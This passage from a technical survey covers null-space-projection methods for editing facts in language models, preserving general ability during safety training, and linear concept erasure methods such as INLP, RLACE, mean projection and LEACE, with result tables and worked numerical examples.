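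BetaEdit restores the penalty on ‖ΔPK₀‖² and recomputes P every 1,000 edits so that the protected keys include those of earlier edits. Liu and colleagues tested it with one edit at a time, which is harder than using batches of 100. They also used a stricter measure of efficacy, which requires the new answer to be more probable than every other answer.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
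|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 300 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | 300 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J 6B | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

On Llama 3, AlphaEdit failed before MEMIT did, which is consistent with the leakage account. On GPT-J it lasted longer, and BetaEdit improved on it only slightly. The table gives reason to doubt one result of the reproduction, in which GPT-J's efficacy fell to 48.28% at 5,000 edits and then rose to 97.83% at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan were themselves unsure whether the recovery was real. The collapse of Llama 3 is better supported, because both studies found it.

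BetaEdit needed both of its changes, the restored penalty and the updated projector, on Llama 3. After 5,000 edits, the full method kept an MMLU score of 59.0%. Without either change, efficacy was zero and the MMLU score was 10.0%. An overly strong penalty reduced efficacy because it left too little room for new facts.

The history term matters at least as much. In another test on Llama 3, efficacy after 2,000 edits was 95.6% with a history term and zero without it. Liu and colleagues prove that the term keeps the total change to the weights smaller, provided the edits do not work against one another. It helps much less when edits share keys. Editors normally take the key from the subject of a fact, such as a person's name. When Liu and colleagues took it from the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", efficacy was only 54.7% after 300 edits, even with the history term.

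### A projector close to the identity

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much AlphaEdit's projector, P, affects editing in *FisherEdit*. On Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen eigenvalues exceed the default threshold, so P removes well under 1% of the 14,336 directions and is almost the identity matrix. When they switched P off, efficacy, generalisation and specificity after 1,000 edits hardly changed for most values of the size penalty λ.

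Changing the regularisation strength λ had much larger effects. At λ = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude and editing collapsed. At 0.001 and above, the updates stayed bounded. Between 0.001 and 1, the exact value made little difference, and the average score on Llama 3 varied by only 0.8 points.

Their own method, FisherEdit, uses a separate penalty on each weight instead of a projector. Each penalty is proportional to the weight's Fisher information, estimated as the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight. The gradient is the component of the key that the weight multiplies, times the sensitivity of the loss to the output that the weight feeds. The penalty is therefore high only where both are large, much like the earlier rule that importance equals variance times sensitivity. The table compares the methods on Llama 3 after 1,000 edits.

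| Method | λ | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, default | 1 | 99.79 | 90.15 | 73.25 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.001 | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 |
| Equal penalty, no projector | 0.001 | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 |
| FisherEdit | 0.001 | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 |

The average score without a projector (87.71) almost equals that of default AlphaEdit (87.73). But the second and third rows are a fairer comparison because they have the same λ, and there the projector appears to add 2.7 points of specificity. AlphaEdit's specificity varied by only about 0.3 points between three shuffled runs, so the difference is probably real, though the projector contributes far less than the theory implies.

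FisherEdit had a modest advantage over default AlphaEdit, averaging 0.9 points higher over the three shuffled runs, mainly because it generalised better. Specificity was almost equal (73.91 against 73.75). FisherEdit took 18 minutes to prepare, using 1,000 questions, while computing AlphaEdit's matrix and projector took nearly 11 hours.

### Combining the two diagnoses

The two diagnoses are compatible, and the second helps explain the first. A projector close to the identity allows edits in nearly every direction, including many that old knowledge uses a little. Yang and colleagues made about 1,000 edits in batches of 100, or only ten updates of the weights. Over so few updates, keeping each one small is enough. Liu and colleagues made thousands of separate updates, so small disturbances to old knowledge could add up. A uniform size penalty slows this buildup but can't keep it out of the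 directions that old facts depend on.

BetaEdit and FisherEdit both use a graded penalty to protect old knowledge. BetaEdit keeps the projector and adds a penalty that depends on how strongly the preserved keys use a direction. FisherEdit drops the projector, and its penalty also depends on how much the loss responds. Yang and colleagues did not run FisherEdit for 10,000 edits, so it is unclear whether its penalty would prevent the long-run collapse.

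*LOKI* (2026) chooses directions using the null space of the model's weights instead of stored keys. It therefore needs no sample of old knowledge, and it reports gains of up to 14% over existing methods. However, this criterion does not guarantee that old outputs stay the same. Old keys can have large components along a direction that the old weights map to zero, and an edit that acts on this direction would then change the outputs for those keys.

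### What a stronger threshold buys and costs

Lowering AlphaEdit's threshold makes P delete more directions. Yang and colleagues found that this raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation. The problem is therefore not only that P deletes too few directions. The keys of new facts resemble those of old ones, so an edit needs some of the same directions that old facts use.

Sugawara and Okada's results on GPT-2 XL show the same trade-off after 5,000 edits. They measured how much of each update's length lay outside AlphaEdit's approximate null space, which was 26.6% for MEMIT and practically zero for AlphaEdit. Specificity was almost identical, at 64.42% for MEMIT and 64.43% for AlphaEdit, so staying inside the subspace did not preserve neighbouring facts any better. AlphaEdit had higher efficacy, at 97.08% against MEMIT's 90.80%.

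In a related test, they divided the edits among ten groups, combined the groups' MEMIT updates and projected the result. Projection raised specificity from 64.3% to 71.9% and lowered efficacy from 90.8% to 82.5%. The projector therefore clearly affected these updates, even though it deletes few directions. Part of the gain in specificity reflects weaker editing, since an unedited model would keep all its old answers.

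BetaEdit's threshold may be much stricter than the stated 0.02. Liu and colleagues describe multiplying K₀K₀ᵀ by λ₁ before discarding eigenvalues above 0.02. With λ₁ = 100, one of the values they tried, this is equivalent to a threshold of 0.0002 on the original matrix. That could explain why the updated projector is essential in BetaEdit, while the default one has almost no effect in AlphaEdit. BetaEdit's restored penalty and history term then have to keep the remaining leaks small.

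Later operations can undo the constraint, whatever the threshold. Sugawara and Okada studied institutions, such as hospitals, that each edit a shared model without revealing their data. Each institution's update has the form ΔP, but an existing merging method multiplies it on the right by another matrix M, and ΔPMK₀ is generally not zero even when PK₀ is. With ten groups of 500 edits, this method put 14% of the update's length outside the subspace, and efficacy fell from 97.1% to 79.7%. Plain averaging kept the update inside the subspace but diluted every edit, leaving efficacy at 31.2%. Sugawara and Okada's method, which also applies the projector when computing the merging weights, reached 94.7%.

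### Null-space constraints in safety training

Researchers have applied similar constraints to image generators and to safety training. Training a language model to refuse harmful requests often reduces its general ability, a loss known as the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this loss in reinforcement learning, where training reinforces the model's responses that a safety classifier rates highly. They collected activations from 1,000 examples of common-sense, maths and coding tasks, kept the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005, and projected every gradient onto them.

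The first two rows of the table give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. The other rows give scores on general tests, where higher is better.

| Test | Llama 3 8B: before | Llama 3 8B: after | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Qwen2.5-7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
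| GSM8K (maths) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |

General ability barely changed, except that Llama's instruction-following score fell by three points. The maths examples used to build the projector came from GSM8K, so the stable score on that test is unsurprising. The MMLU score was equally stable, and because MMLU was not among the sources, this is better evidence that the protection extends beyond the sampled tasks.

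Switching off this projector showed that it was needed, which the same test largely failed to show for AlphaEdit's. Without it, Niu and colleagues found that the models still became safer but lost much of their general ability. They also tried a standard regulariser, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from the original. This preserved general ability but made the safety training much less effective, so regularisation was a poor substitute for the projector here, unlike in AlphaEdit.

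Niu and colleagues' plots suggest that the benefit of projection does not come from smaller training steps, although projection can only shorten a gradient. Projected training moved the weights further than unprojected training, while activations on general prompts moved less. The plots are weak evidence because they use t-SNE, which distorts distances. A stronger test would compare the projector with a random one that deletes the same number of directions.

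The proof has the same gap as AlphaEdit's, because Niu and colleagues also treat small eigenvalues as zero. Reinforcement learning takes many small steps, so leaks could accumulate here too. Many optimisers also rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can push a projected gradient out of the subspace, just as the merging matrix did. The general tests show that any leaks were still tolerable at the end of this training run, but a longer run could do more harm.

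Choosing the threshold required the same compromise as in editing. A lower threshold preserved more general ability but made the models less safe. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 general examples had a similar effect, since more examples use more directions and leave fewer for safety training.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reverses what is protected and what is changed. Fine-tuning a model on an ordinary task can weaken its refusals, so this method protects the directions behind the model's behaviour on harmful prompts and uses a projector to confine the fine-tuning to the remaining ones. It is the clearest success of the switch-off test. The rate of harmful responses was 3.6% with the projector and 52.0% without it, while accuracy on the task hardly changed (28.0% with and 28.6% without).

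The projector may work better here because it protects fewer directions. The method learns its subspace from a few hundred harmful prompts, which may leave many directions almost unused. AlphaEdit is designed to preserve all of the model's knowledge, and the keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts have components in every direction. A narrow sample leaves more directions free for training, but it protects refusals only if later harmful prompts use similar directions to those in the sample.

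## Removing gender with a classifier's direction

Knowledge-editing methods look for directions that a model's existing knowledge hardly uses, whereas removing a concept requires the directions that encode it. Many researchers have tested concept removal on gender. The obvious method, training a linear probe to detect gender and deleting the direction it uses, often works poorly because the direction that best predicts gender is not necessarily the one whose removal best hides it.

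### Hard debiasing

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues examined word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The title gives one of the analogies that the vectors produced. Their remedy, hard debiasing, has three steps:

1. **Identify.** Take the differences between ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and use their first principal component as the gender direction.
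2. **Neutralise.** Delete the component along that direction from every word that is not gendered by definition, then rescale the vector to length one.
3. **Equalise.** Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along the gender direction. "Babysit" is then equally close to both.

Crowd workers judged 150 "she"–"he" analogies generated from the vectors. At least five of the ten workers called 19% of the analogies stereotypes before debiasing and 6% afterwards. Debiasing changed scores on two word-similarity tests and one analogy test by no more than 0.4 points.

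But hard debiasing barely changes how ordinary words relate to one another. If two word vectors of length one have a cosine of 0.6, and each has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction, their cosine after neutralising is (0.6 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.56. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information remains after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, according to the original vectors, and grouped them into two clusters without using the labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 98.25% accuracy before debiasing and 88.88% after.

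Some of this similarity reflects ordinary meaning rather than stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" are both associated with men but are also related for other reasons. A method that removed the clusters entirely would probably remove some of this ordinary meaning too.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues developed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020 to learn the directions from data. They labelled words as male or female by their component along "he" minus "she", then repeatedly trained a linear classifier to predict the labels and projected the embeddings onto its null space. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so n rounds on a two-class concept delete n dimensions.

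On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, while deleting ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced it only to 80.7%. INLP also almost eliminated the gender clusters. However, a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, because INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can use.

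INLP can also make predictions less accurate. The same study used a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT embeddings of their biographies, and compared how often it was correct for men and for women. After 300 rounds of INLP, the average gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but overall accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### An adversarial alternative

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaced the repeated rounds with a contest. A classifier with weights θ tries to predict the concept y, while a projector P, which may delete only k directions, tries to make it fail:

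min over θ, max over P of Σₙ loss(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

RLACE alternates between a small update to the classifier that lowers the loss and a small update to the projector that raises it. Projectors are hard to search over because the average of two projectors is usually not a projector, so RLACE allows such averages during the search. In the GloVe experiment, the search ended close to a true projector.

INLP instead deletes the direction the current classifier uses, regardless of how well the next classifier will do. The table compares the two methods on BERT embeddings of biographies. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.52%.

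| Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32 | 79.14 | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 | 98.98 | 79.09 | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 | 53.21 | 71.94 | 0.099 |
| RLACE, 1 | 52.48 | 78.86 | 0.109 |

Removing one direction with RLACE hid gender from linear classifiers as well as removing 100 directions with INLP did, and it lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 7.2. Like INLP, though, RLACE does not hide gender from nonlinear classifiers, which still recovered it from GloVe vectors with more than 90% accuracy.

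### One direction in GPT-2

An informal experiment compared the gender directions found by a linear probe (equivalent to a single round of INLP) and by RLACE in a 48-layer version of GPT-2. Both methods used activations from the middle of the model for sentences about men and about women. To remove a direction, the experimenter set every activation's component along it to the median value, then let the model continue writing.

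| Direction removed | Accuracy of a new gender probe | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | None |
| Probe's direction | 90% | Hardly any |
| RLACE's direction | About 50% | Sometimes "she" where "he" fitted better |

The cosine between the two directions was 0.6, so they were related but far from identical. The experimenter found the same contrast for left-wing and right-wing politics, and in another model, GPT-Neo-125M. In that model, removing the RLACE direction affected writing on every subject, which suggests that the direction encoded more than gender.

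The evidence about the generated text consists of examples rather than measured rates. The original model wrote "he" in all three continuations of a prompt about someone named Ezra. Removing the RLACE direction reduced this to two, and reversing the component reduced it to none.

The experimenter also swapped the titles of two plots and misread the data at first. The corrected plots show that the probe's direction separates the two groups cleanly, while the activations differ more along RLACE's direction. The mistake did not affect the main result, that the probe's direction was a poor one to delete.

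### Why the best predictor is the wrong direction

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Take four embeddings from each of two classes:

A: (1, 5), (1, 3), (1, 1), (1, −1)

B: (−1, −5), (−1, −3), (−1, −1), (−1, 1)

The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly. The class means differ more on the second (2 for A and −2 for B), but the classes overlap there. A maximum-margin classifier, which maximizes the gap between classes, uses only the first coordinate, so its direction is (1, 0). The difference between the class means is (2, 4), which points along (1, 2).

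Deleting either direction leaves one dimension. The table gives each point's position along it, up to a common scale.

| Direction deleted | Class A | Class B | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's, (1, 0) | 5, 3, 1, −1 | −5, −3, −1, 1 | 75% |
| Difference of means, (1, 2) | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 50% |

Deleting the classifier's direction leaves most of the difference between the means. A second round of INLP would delete the other coordinate, removing everything else along with the concept. Deleting the difference-of-means direction hides the concept in one step and keeps one dimension. This makes the two classes identical in this example, but in general it only makes their means equal.

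Linear regression leads to the same distinction. If the rows of X are the centred embeddings and y codes the classes as +1 and −1, the best linear predictor has weights (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the best single direction to delete is Xᵀy. With two classes of equal size, Xᵀy points along the difference of the means. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ gives more weight to low-variance directions, much as whitening does, because a small but consistent difference is useful for prediction. In the example, the predictor's weights are (1, 0) and Xᵀy is (8, 16).

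In a comment on the GPT-2 experiment, Ravfogel, first author of the INLP and RLACE papers, said the team had also been surprised. RLACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. The proof worked for some objectives, such as removing as much variance as possible, but the claim was false for classification.

### Mean projection

The GPT-2 experimenter found a satisfying explanation in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022). A maximum-margin classifier depends only on points near the edges of the classes, not on where most of the points lie. The paper proposes mean projection instead, which deletes the direction w = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means.

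On GloVe vectors, one mean projection lowered the accuracy of a two-gender classifier to 50.6%. INLP needed 14 rounds to reach about the same level, and in the RLACE study it had not reached that level after 20. Mean projection also disturbed the other words less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), compared with 43 for INLP.

INLP seemed to have one advantage over mean projection. It raised the correlation with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999 from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection raised it only to 0.385. To find out why, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 random projections that favoured high-variance directions, and the average correlation rose to 0.478. Most of INLP's gain therefore had little to do with gender. It may have the same cause as the gains from All-but-the-Top, which deliberately removes high-variance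 directions.

Mean projection is sensitive to extreme points, because a few of them can pull a mean away from the bulk of its class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose using the Tukey median instead, a point with many embeddings on every side of it. They prove that this version works nearly as well as any single projection can in the worst case, but it takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. Mean projection also leaves behind nonlinear information, from which a small neural network still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy.

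### Correctness signals

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when the concept was whether an answer given to a language model is correct. The experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Before removal | After RLACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
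|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |

The activations for correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their means. Within a small subspace, comparing an activation with the two class means worked about as well as a trained probe. Overfitting probably also made INLP less efficient. GPT-2's probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data but about 0.77 on new questions, so some of the directions INLP removed may have reflected patterns specific to the training set.

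In the eight-point example, both coordinates carried information about the class, yet deleting one well-chosen direction was enough. RLACE's success therefore does not mean that correctness occupies only one dimension.

### What the model uses

Probe accuracy measures what can be decoded from embeddings, not what the model uses. The RLACE study deleted one direction from the embeddings of BERT models fine-tuned to predict professions. The accuracy of gender probes fell from 96.89% to 54.59%, but the gap between men and women in profession prediction hardly changed, from 0.123 to 0.117.

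Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether BERT uses a grammatical property. They used INLP to remove the property from BERT's final embeddings, then measured how well the model could still predict words. If accuracy fell, BERT had presumably been using the property.

They added two controls. The first deleted the same number of random directions. The second gave the correct value of the property back to the model and retrained its output layer, to see whether that restored accuracy. Word accuracy was about 94% before removal, and the last three columns show the accuracy afterwards.

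| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Random directions deleted | Property deleted | Property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.00 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
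| End of phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

Part of speech gives the clearest result. Deleting the broad part-of-speech categories lowered the score by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by only about four. *LEACE* later found that models that predict the next word also rely heavily on this information. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random deletion was almost as harmful.

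Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but deleting them slightly improved word prediction. In this test, however, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked those words, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Random deletion lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly.

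A lack of effect is informative only if the removal worked. Deleting the probe's direction in GPT-2 left most of the gender information in place, so the fact that the text barely changed doesn't show that the model didn't use gender.

### Correlated features

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a maximum-margin probe can rely on features correlated with a concept even when the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. The probe uses the correlated features because they widen the margin.

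Suppose the first coordinate encodes a person's profession and the second encodes gender. The gender coordinate alone separates classes A and B in the table, with the nearest points 1 unit from the boundary. The slanted direction (1, 1)/√2 increases that distance to 1.41, so the probe learns that direction instead. The last column shows the embeddings after deleting it.

| Gender | Before | After |
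|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| A | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| A | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| B | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| B | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |
| B | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

Before the projection, a classifier that reads the sign of the first coordinate identified everyone's profession without using gender. After the projection, no one in A has a positive first coordinate and no one in B has a negative one, so the projection has made a fair classifier depend on gender. Another round of INLP would delete the remaining dimension, leaving no information for a classifier to use.

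On four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the useful features as their correlation with the unwanted concept increased, until the main classifier did no better than chance. This also weakens amnesic probing, since damage to something correlated with the property may be what makes word prediction worse.

Ravfogel replied that such cases certainly exist, but that the methods work in practice and researchers can test how robust they are. One such test is the control that gives the property back. It is only partly reassuring because, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, the restored property may help the model compensate for other losses.

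Mean projection has the same problem. In the six-point example, the difference of means points along (1, 7), so it also includes some profession. Profession alone predicts gender correctly for four of the six people, so hiding gender completely requires removing some information about profession. Someone who only wants a classifier to ignore gender may not need to remove any.

### Dormant directions

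A change in the model's output does not prove that the model normally uses a direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for activation patching, which copies an activation's component along some direction from one input to another. They show how two unrelated directions can combine into a misleading one:

- A disconnected direction differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output.
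- A dormant direction can change the output but normally has the same value for both inputs.

We can write an activation's components along these two directions as a pair. Suppose input A has (4, 0), input B has (0, 0), and a researcher patches the combined direction (1, 1)/√2 from A into B. B becomes (2, 2). The first component still has no effect, but the second now changes the output. The patch has activated a pathway that neither input was using, though it looks as if the researcher has found where the model stores the difference between A and B.

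Projection can also activate the dormant direction. For example, deleting the combined direction from A turns (4, 0) into (2, −2). The altered pronouns in GPT-2 are therefore not conclusive evidence that the model normally reads gender from the RLACE direction. The risk is probably smaller in that experiment because the experimenter edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues argue that such illusions are less likely than inside feed-forward blocks.

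The correctness study has a similar gap. Cho and colleagues added the correctness direction to Qwen2-7B's activations while it answered questions. The model's error rate ranged from 52% to 61% depending on the sign and size of the addition, while random directions had almost no effect. This shows that the direction can influence answers, but so could a dormant direction, which the model doesn't normally use. To show that a model normally uses a direction, researchers also need to trace which parts of the model write to it and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for a direction in GPT-2 that encodes the positions of names in a sentence.

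## Removing a concept in closed form, and what remains

Mean projection hides a two-class concept from linear classifiers by removing the direction between the class means from the embeddings. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes the same direction but uses an oblique (non-orthogonal) projection, which changes the embeddings less. A formula gives this projection directly, without repeatedly training classifiers. Nonlinear classifiers can often still detect the concept. Newer methods try to hide it from them too, but they are slower and have weaker guarantees.

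### Why zero covariance is enough

Code a two-class concept as z = 1 or z = 0. Its covariance with an embedding x is the vector

s = Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where p is the share of embeddings with z = 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. It is zero exactly when the means are equal. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues proved that this condition is equivalent to linear guardedness. The argument has two halves:

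1. Suppose both classes have the mean μ, and a linear predictor gives each embedding the score wᵀx + b. Standard losses are convex, so the average loss over many scores is at least as large as the loss at their average. The average score is wᵀμ + b in both classes. Giving everyone that one score does at least as well, so no linear predictor beats the best constant guess.
2. Suppose s is not zero. Start with the constant guess that everyone has z = 1 with probability p, so that w = 0. The gradient of the logarithmic loss with respect to w is E[(p − z)x], which equals −s. A small step along s lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant guess.

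"Better" here means lower loss, not higher accuracy. Suppose class A has the values −3, 1, 1 and 1, and class B has 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both means are zero, so logistic regression minimizes its loss by giving every point a probability of 50%. But a rule that assigns positive values to A and negative values to B classifies six of the eight points correctly.

A concept with more than two classes has one covariance vector per class. These vectors add up to zero, so erasing a concept with k classes deletes at most k − 1 dimensions.

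### Finding the smallest edit

Any projection P with Ps = 0 hides the concept. LEACE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change, E‖x − Px‖². Suppose the embeddings have mean zero and covariance matrix C, and let Dx = x − Px be the change. Then Ps = 0 means Ds = s.

1. **Whiten.** Replace x with x̃ = C^(−1/2)x, which has a variance of 1 in every direction. Its covariance with the concept is s̃ = C^(−1/2)s.
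2. **Project.** Write the change as Dx = Mx̃. Its mean square is the sum of the squared entries of M, and the condition becomes Ms̃ = s. The smallest matrix that turns s̃ into s is M = ss̃ᵀ/‖s̃‖², because it ignores everything perpendicular to s̃. In whitened space, this amounts to an orthogonal projection that deletes s̃.
3. **Unwhiten.** Returning to the original coordinates gives

Px = x − (bᵀx / bᵀs) s, where b = C⁻¹s.

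Up to scale, b is the weight vector of the best linear predictor, the kind of direction that INLP deletes, and s is the direction that mean projection deletes. LEACE moves each embedding along s, and b determines how far.

For example, take two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and let s point along (1, 1). Whitening halves the first coordinate, so s̃ points along (0.5, 1). The orthogonal projection in whitened space is [[0.8, −0.4], [−0.4, 0.2]], written row by row, and unwhitening turns it into

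P = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.2, 0.2]].

This matrix maps (1, 1) to (0, 0), as required. It subtracts 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ from each coordinate, while the orthogonal projection subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The mean squared changes are

LEACE: 2 × (0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1) = 1.6

Orthogonal: 2 × (0.5² × 4 + 0.5² × 1) = 2.5

LEACE uses mainly the low-variance coordinate to determine how much to subtract. The two coordinates have the same covariance with the concept, but the low-variance one contains less unrelated variation, so it gives a less noisy estimate of the concept.

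LEACE reduces the total variance in this example from 5 to 3.4, but it can lengthen individual embeddings. The point (1, −1) becomes (1.6, −0.4), and its squared length rises from 2 to 2.72. This growth could compound if someone applies LEACE at many layers to inputs unlike those used to fit it.

LEACE makes the smallest edit only among affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, derived a smaller edit by allowing any function of the embedding. This method first estimates f(x), the probability that an embedding with value x has the concept, then subtracts a multiple of s proportional to f(x) − p. However, f(x) is hard to estimate accurately in high dimensions.

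### Concept scrubbing

Deleting a concept at one layer may not stop a language model from using it, because later layers can compute it again from the surrounding words. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the input of every layer. They fit the projections one layer at a time, from first to last, with the earlier edits already applied, because a projection fitted to unedited activations would use the wrong covariances.

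One experiment removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia models and measured their loss in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. The model therefore relies heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

It is less certain how heavily the models rely on part-of-speech information. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) deletes the same covariance directions as LEACE, but with an orthogonal projection, and it raised the loss to 3.24. Much of that increase must come from damage to other information, and some of LEACE's may too. In Pythia 12B, scrubbing with LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that would result from guessing tokens by their overall frequency. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least as well as such guessing.

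### Gender in BERT embeddings

*LEACE* also tests the method on BERT embeddings of biographies. One projection reduced the accuracy of linear gender classifiers to chance. The next table shows its effect on a profession classifier. The gap is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies their profession, averaged over professions.

| Embeddings and classifier | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
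|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, retrained classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Retraining recovered less than a point of accuracy but brought back most of the gap. This can happen even when gender is linearly guarded, because guardedness makes the means for men and women equal across the whole dataset, not within each profession.

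The two requirements can conflict. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. A coordinate that equals 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon has the same value for men and women in the same profession, but its mean is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. To make those means equal, an eraser must either discard the information about profession or introduce a difference between men and women in the same profession. LEACE is therefore a way to hide a concept, and it does not guarantee a fairer classifier.

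### Language and source in document embeddings

Erasure can help when comparing documents by content. *The Medium Is Not the Message* applies LEACE to document embeddings, with each document's source or language as the concept to erase. In the Swiss court summaries, the strongest principal component separated German from French before erasure, and the two clusters merged afterward.

The benefit was larger in collections whose first principal component held more of the variance. This makes sense because a language difference along a high-variance direction strongly affects the distances between documents. But the comparison covers only three collections, and the other two are US Supreme Court cases and a set from the SemEval competition.

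LEACE needs labels, unlike deleting the first principal component, but it can find a concept however much variance it accounts for. The same study also tested finding pairs of translations by similarity, and erasing language information never made the results worse.

### Preserving information about a task

LEACE disturbs embeddings as little as possible on average, but the part it disturbs may be the part that someone needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. If y is the label for the main task, such as a person's profession, their projection must satisfy

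P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

Of the projections that meet both conditions, the one from Holstege and colleagues changes the embeddings least. They call it SPLINCE in their NeurIPS paper and SPLICE in the preprint. Like LEACE, it whitens the embeddings, projects them and then reverses the whitening, but its projection in whitened space is usually oblique. No projection can meet both conditions if the concept and the task covary with the embeddings along the same direction.

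In the example with variances 4 and 1, suppose the task's covariance points along (1, 0). All three projections reduce an embedding to the single number t = x₁ − x₂, but they place it along different lines.

| Method | Edited embedding | Task covariance after editing | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | (0.5t, −0.5t) | (0.5, −0.5) | 2.5 |
| LEACE | (0.8t, −0.2t) | (0.8, −0.2) | 1.6 |
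| SPLINCE | (t, 0) | (1, 0) | 2.0 |

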